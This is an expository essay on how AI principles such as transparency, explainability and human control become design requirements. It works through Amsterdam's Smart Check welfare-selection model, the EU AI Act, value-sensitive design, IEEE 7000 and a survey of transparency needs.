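# From AI principles to system design: how people interpret transparency, explainability and human control, and why accountability is easier to regulate

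## AI principles and the people who must apply them

AI principles are general statements of what AI systems, or the organisations that make and use them, should respect. "AI should be transparent" is a typical one; others call for explainability, human control, accountability, privacy or fairness. Governments, companies and expert bodies published dozens of lists of such principles in the late 2010s, and the lists use many of the same words. Designers still have to work out how to apply these principles, and people who agree on one can want quite different things from it.

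In 2019, Amsterdam city staff began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and in 2023 they piloted it on real applications. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics of each applicant, including total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications with high scores. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, investigating an application can delay payments that people need, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. What would make such a system transparent?

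Citizens may differ in how much they want to know. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, quotes Mrs. Ceylan, a benefit recipient who addressed a council committee in Rotterdam in December 2021. She wanted citizens to have "complete insight into their data", including files, notifications, notes and whatever else the municipality knows or does. In Amsterdam, a member of the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, recalled a much narrower question, which was whether the model would work to her advantage or disadvantage.

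The caseworker already has the file but doesn't know why it was flagged. Openresearch Amsterdam, the city's research platform, calls Smart Check "transparent and explainable" roughly in the sense that employees could see which data led to the decision to look further. The developers also treated transparency as a property of the model itself. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", whose predictions people can trace back to the inputs more easily than those of most machine learning models.

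An auditor needs different information from the other people involved, and the city could have satisfied any one of them without informing the rest. The city listed Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, where the *Researchworthiness* page still gives the tool's purpose, impact assessments and status, "out of use". The journalists obtained much more through a public records request, including several versions of the model and data on how it had scored actual applicants. They used these to find that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a pattern the city had not looked for. Neither the register entry nor a perfect explanation of one applicant's score would have revealed this pattern, because it exists only across many cases.

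### Words at different levels

Some of the confusion comes from lists that mix different kinds of things. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon noticed that guidelines mention equality, responsibility and auditability as if they were alike. The paper classes equality as a value, responsibility as a principle and auditability as a requirement.

A value is something worth protecting, and a principle turns it into a general demand on AI systems or their makers. A norm says what ought to happen in a certain kind of situation. A design requirement is a concrete property that somebody can test, and a design feature is the part of the system or procedure that meets it. In the benefits office, the value might be respect for claimants, the principle "the system should be transparent", the norm "people under investigation should learn why", and the requirement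 "the letter names the inputs that raised the score most". The feature would be the field in the letter template that prints those inputs. Operationalising a principle means turning the general demand into requirements that people can build and check. Someone else could start from the same principle and arrive at a public register instead of a letter.

Four principles raise this problem in different ways. Transparency means making information about a system and the organisation behind it available to some audience for some purpose. Explainability means being able to give a person understandable reasons for a system's output or behaviour. Human control means that people can direct, correct or stop a system, and that the system responds to their reasons. Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

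Transparency, explainability and human control all depend on what a particular person can understand or do, so it matters which person the designer has in mind. Designers call anyone who uses a system a direct stakeholder, and anyone who feels its effects without using it an indirect stakeholder. In a tool like Smart Check, caseworkers are direct stakeholders. Claimants and their children are indirect stakeholders, and they have the most to lose even though they never see the screen.

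People cannot reliably guess what those affected by an AI system think of it. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions, in which people who did not receive benefits systematically overestimated how far recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for a realistic answer. Development teams presumably consist mostly of people who do not receive benefits, so they will probably overestimate recipients' trust too.

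### Where the lists came from

The many lists of AI principles confused even people who studied them. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalls that in early 2018 a new set of principles seemed to appear "every other day", with recurring vocabulary but no way to tell how similar the documents were. To find out, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues compared 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and sorted 47 principles into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values.

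Reviewers who used other samples identified different core principles. Rudschies and colleagues compared reviews and found that justice or fairness was the only core principle common to all of them. They point out that Thilo Hagendorff's review found only three minimum requirements (privacy, fairness and accountability), while Anna Jobin's team listed transparency but not accountability. The well-known consensus on AI principles therefore results partly from how each reviewer grouped the words.

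It also hides differences between the kinds of organisation that wrote the lists. Rudschies and colleagues analysed 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019 and recorded which principles each one mentioned. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of documents:

| Principle | Public bodies (14) | Experts (14) | Companies and other private actors (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 14 | 13 | 11 |
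| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Intelligibility | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Contestability | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Almost everybody favours transparency, but fewer private actors support a principle the closer it comes to something an individual could insist on, such as understanding a decision or contesting it. Rudschies and colleagues observe that private actors tend to choose principles for which technical fixes or laws already exist. They suspect self-interest, though the counts alone cannot establish a motive. The numbers are also so small that one document more or less changes the private share by eight percentage points. The sample contains only texts in English, few of them from the Global South, and counting mentions of a word does not show what the writers meant by it.

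### From lists to law

The lists of principles predate comprehensive AI legislation. The European Union has since used some of their terms in the AI Act, a regulation published in July 2024 that sets stricter rules for systems that pose greater risk.

The Act assigns duties by role, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces its definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. Public authorities can be either. Amsterdam developed Smart Check in house and ran it on its own applicants, so it would have been both if the Act had applied at the time.

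The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can count as high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, or part of one. It can also qualify by serving a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. *Recital 58* says benefits are included because applicants typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority.

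The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) show that a model can be high-risk even if it only selects files and a person then decides. In an example very close to Smart Check, a system flags applications for sickness benefit as possibly fraudulent before a case handler takes over. The system is high-risk because the flag itself exposes the applicant to scrutiny, delay or refusal. A tool that only works out which office should assess an application is not high-risk. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, but they leave an office little room to argue that its model is mere support.

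The duties arrive in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates; the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) puts its publication on 24 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the resulting timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
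| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; most of the penalties chapter |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including most transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus; a transparency duty for certain generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products |

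A benefits office that runs a selection model today has another year before the Act's high-risk rules apply to it, but data protection law already does.

### Mittelstadt's argument, and what the law has changed

The best-known case against relying on the lists, Mittelstadt's (2019) *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, predates all of this. Mittelstadt counted at least 84 initiatives and observed that their principles had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. Principles have had real influence in medicine, Mittelstadt argues, because medicine supports them in four ways that AI development does not. The argument depends on this comparison, and Mittelstadt concedes that the principles have not been an unqualified success even among doctors. But the conclusion that agreement on principles is no guarantee of ethical AI is modest, and it could hold even if one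 or two of the premises were wrong.

Doctors share the aim of improving patients' health and owe them a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put patients' interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders, and developers, users and affected people may want incompatible things, so ethical decisions become a competition between interests. Hospitals also face commercial pressure, but in Mittelstadt's view strict regulation keeps it from overriding patients' welfare.

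A public benefits office has no shareholders, but its interests can still conflict with those of claimants. Amsterdam projected that its algorithm would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The Participation Council noted that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, called the algorithm disproportionate and asked the city to stop. The AI Act imposes duties on both providers and deployers, but none is a duty of loyalty to the claimant, so Mittelstadt's premise that such duties are missing largely holds.

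Medicine has long rewritten its rules after failures. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847, and the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1978 both followed abuses of research subjects. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good developer does. They often work in large teams and may never learn how their choices affected people. Without a shared account of good practice, words such as "fairness" remain what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. Reasonable people hold conflicting interpretations of them, and the conflict surfaces only when somebody has to build something. The law has changed a little in this respect. The European Commission's draft guidelines contain many worked examples, somewhat like a casebook, but the examples explain which systems count as high-risk and do not set a professional standard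 for good work.

AI development also lacks proven methods for translating principles into practice. People have to turn a principle into mid-level norms and then into low-level requirements, and at each step they make choices that the principle does not dictate. Mittelstadt concludes that the authority of a widely shared principle does not extend to the requirements people derive from it, so each step needs its own justification. Methods for building values into technology exist, such as value-sensitive design and participatory design, but Mittelstadt objects that researchers had tried them mostly in academic settings. The methods also bring values and stakeholders into the design process without showing how far the finished product reflects them.

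The EU is trying to solve the translation problem with harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a system a legal presumption of compliance if it follows them. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing, they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. There is also a dispute about how transparently the standards are being written, which the European Ombudsman addressed in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November. The translation problem is probably the most important of the four premises now, because a regulator can hardly enforce a requirement that nobody has worked out.

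Weak enforcement is the premise that the law has changed most. In 2019 a doctor could lose a licence for misconduct, whereas a software engineer could at worst lose membership of a professional association and keep working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on engineers' everyday decisions, and a meta-analysis in which codes made a difference only where organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them. The AI Act now has penalties, and since August 2026 authorities have been able to enforce the rules that already apply. It is still unclear how vigorously they will do so. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil society groups are pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement.

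These penalties fall on organisations. Mittelstadt would probably welcome that, having argued that AI ethics should address businesses as well as individual developers, but the same paper also proposed licensing the people who develop high-risk AI. The Act creates no such licence, so an engineer can go on developing these systems after their employer is fined.

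## How a value becomes a design requirement

In 2013, Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed the value hierarchy, a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. It was the best-known candidate for a method of turning principles into requirements when Mittelstadt complained in 2019 that AI developers had no proven one. In *Design for values* (2024), van de Poel allows each level to have sublevels, so transparency can stand between a broader value, such as respect for claimants, and the norms that serve it.

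Van de Poel's standard example is housing for laying hens, which the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts from a lecture. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

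Designers can read the hierarchy in both directions. Going down is specification, in which they work out what the value demands in this setting and then what the product must be like to meet that demand. Going up, they ask what each item is for. The floor area is there for the sake of living space, which is there for the sake of the hens' welfare. This question also works for finished products whose makers never wrote down any values. Suppose a fraud model flags every application above a certain score, and the only reason anyone can give for the cut-off is that investigators can handle 50 cases a week. Then the cut-off exists for the sake of the office's workload, regardless of what the policy document says about fairness.

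### When a specification is adequate

A specification is adequate if, in the context at hand, meeting the requirement counts as serving the norm, and serving the norm counts as serving the value. Logic alone can't settle this. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* quotes van de Poel's remark that the process "is hardly deductive" and calls for judgement and creativity. In the hen example, anyone with a ruler can check that a cage provides 450 square centimetres, which is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, but judging whether that is "enough" takes knowledge of hens. It also helps to ask whether a design could meet every requirement on the list and still plainly fail the norm. If it could, the list is incomplete.

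Two adequate specifications of a value can be incompatible, usually because people understand the value differently. Van de Poel separates specification from an earlier step, conceptualisation, which clarifies what the value means, largely without regard to the product. The moral and legal literature contains at least three conceptions of privacy: secrecy, where others don't know things about a person; control, where people decide who gets their information and for what; and contextual integrity, where information flows only as the norms of the setting allow, as when patients tell their doctor something they would not tell their employer.

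Van de Poel applies all three to a health app. Designers who think of privacy as secrecy will collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. Designers who think of it as control need a database of each user's sharing decisions and an interface for revising them, so they must hold data that the secrecy version would avoid. Designers who think of it as contextual integrity must first establish the norms of data sharing, then build them into the app. The Delft Design for Values Institute gives another example, from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, in which two incompatible defaults could each protect privacy in a hospital records system. The designers might open each field only to authorised staff, while a critic who equates privacy with control would give access only to the patient.

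Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) argue in *Design for values and conceptual engineering* that people often overlook how much design requirements depend on which conception of a value the designers choose. The Delft institute's report criticises van de Poel's diagram on similar grounds and proposes adding a fourth level, between values and norms, to record that choice.

The hierarchy doesn't say which adequate specification to prefer. Van de Poel suggested in the lecture that people could also use it to map a disagreement. Stakeholders may produce different hierarchies for the same product, and comparing them shows whether they disagree about the meaning of the value, a norm, a requirement or the weight of one value against another. When someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all, van de Poel acknowledged that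 the method doesn't cover what to design. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised much the same issue when it asked the city to stop work on Smart Check, and no choice of requirements for the letter to claimants would have resolved it.

### The benefits office, worked through

Suppose an office has decided to use a selection model and wants it to be transparent. The table gives one hierarchy for the claimant and one for an outside auditor. The figures are illustrative.

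| Level | Claimant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Transparency | Transparency |
| Norm | A selected person can contest the selection | An outsider can find out whether the model treats groups unequally |
| Requirement | Within five working days of the selection, the office sends a letter naming the data that the model used about this person and explaining how to correct them | The office keeps every model version, input, score and investigation result for five years, and hands them over within ten working days of a request |
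| Test | At least 80% of test readers can identify an item to correct | An analyst can reproduce 1,000 past scores and compare how often the model wrongly flagged applicants with and without children |

In the claimant's column, the letter must come quickly so that claimants can correct errors before an investigation can delay their payments. It must name the data because claimants cannot dispute a wrong number of addresses unless they know the office has counted them. For the test, the office could give each reader the details of an invented household and a letter that gets one detail wrong. Four out of five readers would have to find the mistake. The readers should resemble actual claimants, since the office's own staff would probably do much better. Even if 80% of all readers pass, most of those in a particular group, such as people who read Dutch poorly, could fail. The office might therefore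 set a minimum pass rate for each group, or offer help by telephone.

The office could meet this requirement with a letter that passes the test and then ignore every reply, which would leave claimants unable to contest anything. So the list needs more items, for instance that an official with the power to withdraw the selection reads each reply, and that the office calculates a new score after any correction. A claimant whose data are all accurate may still object that having had several addresses is a poor reason to suspect anyone. If the office wants to allow such objections, it must test whether readers can find and use a way to object to the rule as well as to the data.

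The letter is of little use to the auditor, who needs stored scores and outcomes to find a pattern like the one in Smart Check, including those of people the model did not select. Claimants would gain almost nothing from an archive of model versions.

Transparency can lead to different specifications even for one audience. Mrs. Ceylan, the benefit recipient who spoke in Rotterdam, wanted complete insight into her data, files and notes. A letter containing all of that would be long, and readers might well miss the error. They would be more likely to find it in a short letter, but that would not give her what she asked for. Both letters count as transparency towards the claimant. In this case the office can send the short letter and provide the full file on request, but it first has to learn that some claimants want the file, for example through workshops.

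### Value-sensitive design

The value hierarchy starts from a value and a group of stakeholders, which somebody must first identify. Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a broader method that includes this step. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and colleagues at the University of Washington developed it for information systems, starting in the 1990s according to *About VSD*, a page on the approach's own website. Designers using VSD are meant to distinguish between their own values, the values that the technology explicitly supports and the values of direct and indirect stakeholders.

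VSD consists of three kinds of investigation. Conceptual investigations identify the stakeholders and the values at stake, and define those values. Empirical investigations study the stakeholders through methods such as interviews, surveys and experiments. Technical investigations examine how existing technology supports or hinders the values and how a new design could support them. Friedman and colleagues offer a starting list of thirteen values, including privacy, autonomy, accountability, freedom from bias, courtesy and calmness.

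The investigations are supposed to inform one another repeatedly. In the benefits office, the conceptual work might produce the norm that claimants can contest their selection. The first trial of the letter, an empirical investigation, might show that only half the readers spot the error, so the designers rewrite it. A technical investigation might then show that the number of addresses comes from a population register that the office cannot change. The designers would then have to return to the conceptual work, because they had assumed that whoever receives a complaint can also fix the problem.

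In practice this back-and-forth seems to be rare. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied value sensitive design to AI. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 carried out all three kinds, but only one reported repeating any phase. An earlier review of 17 projects outside AI found four that did. The true number could be higher, because some teams may have iterated without reporting it and the 2026 review excluded studies that altered the method. Still, repetition is the method's main safeguard against bad first guesses, so one would expect more studies to report it.

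Translating values into requirements is the other weak spot. Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026), in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*, note that VSD contains no concrete procedure for this step, which is why designers borrow van de Poel's hierarchy. Most of the technical investigations that Cociancig and Heuer read involved some such translation, but few described a structured way of doing it. Researchers typically reported only that they had translated a value into norms. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) cites a recent systematic review that found only two studies on how to get from abstract values to concrete requirements.

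### Systems that learn after release

A machine learning system may change after its designers have tested it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, illustrate this difficulty with an imaginary tax office that trains a neural network to select declarations for extra scrutiny.

The office wants the network to be free from bias. Its designers can specify this as a ban on using ethnicity, and can also ban postcodes, which can stand in for it. The network may still pick up bias from unrepresentative training data or from the past judgements of civil servants. If it keeps learning from which investigations uncover fraud, it may develop a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can identify from its variables. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent and opaque, and say that a system can "disembody" the values its designers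 put into it.

They change VSD in three ways. They adopt seven principles from an existing project on AI for social good as norms for the middle of the hierarchy, such as testing a system in small steps and fitting explanations to the person who receives them. They also separate values that a design should promote from values that it must respect. Designers usually turn values to promote into criteria to meet as far as possible, and values to respect into constraints that no acceptable design may break. For the tax office, detecting fraud would be a criterion and fairness a constraint, so designers would reject a model that found more fraud by singling out a minority.

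The last change extends the process over the system's whole life. Designers analyse the context, identify values, formulate requirements and build prototypes. After release, they keep monitoring the system and begin again if it drifts. Trials should grow gradually, as trials of new drugs do. Umbrello and van de Poel demonstrate the process retrospectively on a German app that collected health data during the COVID-19 pandemic. The demonstration therefore shows that the categories fit a real case, but not that the process would have produced a better app.

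### A standard and an ethics board

Value sensitive design (VSD) gives design teams considerable freedom, but some organisations want a fixed procedure that is clear and traceable, a contrast Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) draw in *Value based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, published the IEEE 7000 standard in 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022.

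A team that follows the standard first describes the planned system, its context and its stakeholders. It then looks for affected values by considering harms and benefits (utilitarianism), effects on people's character (virtue ethics) and obligations that the system might breach (duty ethics). The team groups the results by value, ranks the groups and derives "ethical value requirements", which can be technical or organisational. Finally, it uses risk analysis to turn these into system requirements, with a more detailed assessment where the risk is high.

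For the benefits office, an ethical value requirement might be that claimants can contest a selection in time. In the risk analysis, the team would look for ways this could fail, such as the letter arriving after the office has already held back a payment. The resulting system requirement would be that the software prevents the office from holding back a payment before the letter has been sent. Anyone who later wonders why this block exists can trace it through the record to the value. The record makes the team's choices easier to criticise, but it doesn't ensure that they are good.

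Software can do part of the checking. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) expresses values as goals and then as formal rules, which a program can check for errors and contradictions before anyone builds the system. The researchers tried this on a network of medical sensors worn on the body. Such a program could warn the office that one rule requires it to delete scores after a year and another requires it to keep them for five, but it could not check whether either rule helps claimants.

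Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, are more concerned with who translates principles into practice. They write about defence, where the UK, the US, Australia and NATO have all issued AI principles. If developers interpret the principles themselves, they may choose whichever reading is convenient. If an institution leaves the job to its employees, they may lack the expertise and resources to make the moral decisions involved. Taddeo and colleagues therefore assign the task to an independent ethics board. The board should include experts, defence institutions, technology providers and representatives of civil society, and should seek norms that all sides can accept as fair.

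The board works in three steps:

1. It chooses a level of abstraction, meaning the features of the AI lifecycle that it will look at. Taddeo and colleagues suggest six stages, from procurement to retirement, and for each stage the accountable actors and the ethical risks. With too few stages the board could overlook a risk, and with too many the guidance would become unwieldy.
2. It interprets each principle by its purpose, as some courts interpret constitutions, and derives requirements for every stage. The authors reject a purely literal reading because it can defeat the aim of the principle.
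3. It sets criteria for balancing principles that conflict. A lack of transparency from a supplier matters more in a weapon than in back-office software, so the board would tolerate less of it there.

Their worked example uses the UK Ministry of Defence's principle of human-centricity, which calls for respect for everyone a system affects, including the targets of military action. Before a project could leave the procurement stage, it would need an analysis of ethical risks with an effective plan to reduce them, a cost-benefit analysis showing that any breach of rights is proportionate, and a comparison showing that the proposed system is more sustainable than the alternatives. The supplier would also need effective transparency policies and robust ways of tracing its work.

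Taddeo and colleagues stress that these requirements are hypothetical, since no such board drew them up, and do not specify how an organisation would verify them. The research had UK defence funding, and Taddeo sits on the ministry's ethics advisory board. Most of the requirements are demands for documents. An official can easily check that a risk analysis exists, but checking whether its plan is "effective" would take at least one more round of specification. The board seems a more useful idea than the requirements, because a project would have to meet its conditions before proceeding, whereas Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise.

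### Objections to designing for values

Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that VSD lacks an ethical theory. Suppose claimants want a detailed letter, investigators want a vague one so that fraudsters learn nothing, and managers want a cheap one. VSD helps the office discover and record these wishes, but it contains no theory of which should prevail.

Friedman and her co-author David Hendry deliberately left the theory out because they considered moral discourse "rife with disagreement". Van de Poel adds that other critics have accused VSD of the opposite fault, assuming too many universal values. He argues that a design method shouldn't commit to one moral theory when people disagree about morality. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help the office write its letter.

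Another reply is to add a theory. Naomi Jacobs combined VSD with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central human capabilities. Maocheia-Ricci and Law generalise the idea by having designers choose a political philosophy that suits the community they are working with. Their example, so far only a proposal, uses Eva Kittay's criticism of John Rawls. Rawls listed goods that a just society should distribute fairly, such as income and freedom of movement, and Kittay added care for dependants and support for the people who care for them. A benefits office that adopted Kittay's list would have a specific reason to protect parents and carers from wrongful investigations. Designers would still have to justify choosing Kittay over, for example, a theory that puts taxpayers first. But they would make this contested choice earlier and more openly, which is an improvement, and for a public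 office the law already narrows the options.

A related worry is that people can value things they ought not to. In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, Jacobs lists this among the most prominent challenges for VSD, and *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* finds the method poorly equipped to tell defensible ethical values from users' preferences. Even if a survey found that most residents wanted the office to investigate foreigners more often, the office could not infer from this what the model should do.

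Van de Poel agrees that designers shouldn't accept stakeholders' stated values uncritically, and wants them to ask which values there is reason to pursue. Designers and their clients should examine this with others rather than decide it alone, and stay open to values that no stakeholder mentioned. This reply seems right in principle, but it gives whoever runs the examination a good deal of power. An office could, for example, dismiss claimants' demand for their complete files as a mere preference. This is a reason to include somebody independent, as Taddeo and colleagues propose.

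Turning a value into specific requirements also loses part of it. The claimant's letter can meet its deadline and pass its reading test while the model wrongly flags parents more often than other people. At van de Poel's lecture, a participant remarked that what is easy to measure is not necessarily valuable. A manager with a target of 80% will be tempted to improve the figure even if claimants are no better able to contest anything.

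Designers can reduce the loss by writing several requirements for each norm and regularly asking what each requirement is for. Cociancig and Heuer recommend checking translations against comparable systems or showing mock-ups to designers for feedback. But Van de Poel concedes that there are no good methods yet for checking whether a design embeds the values its makers intended, and that few projects have applied the approach from start to finish and systematically evaluated the result. This objection has the weakest reply of the four. The office can show that it met its requirements much more easily than it can show that it became transparent.

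Values change after a system is in use. New values emerge, or old ones turn out to matter for a technology that seemed unrelated to them. Their relative importance, meaning or best specification can also change. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, made people feel watched even when it wasn't recording. Its designers therefore needed to consider the privacy of physical space, which requirements about data would not have covered, as well as the privacy of information.

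The usual reply, as Umbrello and van de Poel propose, is to monitor and redesign. The office can write this into the hierarchy, for example by repeating the reading test every year, recalculating the error rates every quarter and giving a named manager the power to suspend the model. These checks will show when people no longer understand a letter or when the model has drifted. They won't reveal a value that nobody has thought of measuring, so the office would also have to keep asking claimants what bothers them.

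## Transparency: what is disclosed, to whom and for what

Transparency means that someone discloses something to someone for some purpose. The benefits office might tell claimants which data led to their selection so that they can contest it, or give an auditor several years of scores to check for unequal treatment. People can easily agree that "the system should be transparent" because the sentence doesn't specify what should be disclosed, to whom or for what purpose.

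Changing just one part of a disclosure (who discloses, what, to whom or for what purpose) can change what a designer has to build. If the auditor wants to know whether the model saves money, an archive of scores and investigation results is no longer enough, because the auditor also needs staff hours and the sums recovered. If a supplier, rather than the office, built the model, the office can only pass on what the supplier has told it.

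Openness, traceability and explainability are easy to confuse with transparency. Openness means that anyone can obtain the thing itself, such as a model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), whether or not they have any use for it. Traceability means that someone can reconstruct from the records how an output was produced, but an office could keep perfect records without disclosing them. Explainability concerns the reasons for an output, and an office could explain each selection well without disclosing how often the model is wrong.

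Computer scientists often use "transparency" in a narrower sense. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) compares research on explainable AI with the AI Act, which was then still a draft. The researchers it covers tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, roughly that a skilled person can follow how it gets from input to output. The law treats it as a quality of the relations among a system, its users, its developers and society, and values it as a means to other ends. Amsterdam's developers could therefore call their model transparent in the technical sense even if claimants had not yet been told anything about it.

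Gyevnar and colleagues think designers should ask which of their decisions help or hinder the kind of transparency the law is meant to achieve, rather than read the legal requirements as engineering instructions. This seems right, but designers can only answer that question once they know who the information is for and what it will be used for.

### Where opacity comes from

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way machine learning works at scale. Disclosure reduces some of these much more than others.

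Secrecy is the easiest case, because the organisation has the information and could release it, but it is also common. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, cite a Stanford index that scores the developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Companies may fear competitors, copyright claims or attacks on their systems, and a benefits office may fear that applicants will learn how to avoid selection. An office that can't publish its selection rules can sometimes show them to a regulator instead.

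Technical illiteracy depends on the reader as much as on the system. A claimant may find a file of model weights meaningless even if a statistician finds it clear, and publishing more such files does not help the claimant. The office can write a different document for claimants or make sure that someone competent reads the files for them.

Opacity from scale remains even when an organisation discloses everything to experts. A large model combines so many learned numbers, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that its own developers may not know why it produced a given output. Disclosure still helps because outsiders can compare the model's error rates for different groups without understanding any individual output, as the journalists did with Smart Check.

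### A firm that publishes all its code

If a lender publishes all the code behind its credit decisions, but its borrowers cannot program, people could disagree about whether the lender is transparent. It has hidden nothing, and the borrowers' ignorance is not its fault, but they know no more than before.

The firm is open, and under the four-place definition it is transparent to programmers who want to find mistakes in the code, though even they may need the weights and training data if the system learned its behaviour. It is not transparent to borrowers who want to contest a refusal, so if the disclosure was meant to help them do that, the firm has disclosed the wrong thing. The EU's Court of Justice has taken a similar view under data protection law, where a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation.

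Under this definition, transparency is a relation between a firm and its audience, so a firm could become less transparent without doing anything, for example if the one programmer in town who used to read its code moved away. This would be hard to accept if transparency were purely a virtue of the firm, but other relations work the same way. A letter in Dutch, for instance, informs fewer people in some neighbourhoods than in others. A law can still be fair to firms by holding them responsible only for audiences they could have foreseen.

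Published code can also help people who never read it, provided that someone else does. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience. Smart Check had three newsrooms with the skills and time to analyse the model. Most systems will never attract that much attention, so a firm could publish everything and reasonably hope that nobody examines it. A designer who relies on expert readers should therefore be able to name them and check that they have the time and a reason to read.

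### What end-users, builders and policymakers want

Until recently, there was little evidence on how different groups see transparency in generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and members of product teams) and 56 policymakers or policy advisers.

The survey covered 13 features. Users might see six of them while using a system: a label saying the output comes from AI, a plain-language explanation, an indication of confidence, limits on what the system is for, sources, and the standing instructions given to the chatbot. The other seven concerned how organisations build and govern a system: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy information, and ways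 to complain or seek redress.

Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5 and said whether it was available in a generative AI tool they used regularly or had used recently. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available, excluding those who didn't know. They called the difference the gap.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
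|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Mean importance (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Mean availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Mean gap, as given in the text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Mean gap, as given in a figure note | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Aware of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Aware of system cards, or have used them | 29% | 73% | 68% |

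The paper gives two slightly different sets of mean gaps. Subtracting its mean availability from its mean importance gives 35.0, 18.6 and 23.0, so the 17 for builders is probably too low. The order of the groups is the same in every version, and end-users have by far the largest gap.

The groups' aims were much more alike. All three most often chose being able to trust that the output is accurate and protecting personal data as the two things that matter most when they use AI tools. Every group also put privacy among its top two goals for transparency, alongside safety and reliability for end-users and policymakers, and fairness for builders. The groups also rated the features as about equally important, so the differences in the gap come almost entirely from availability.

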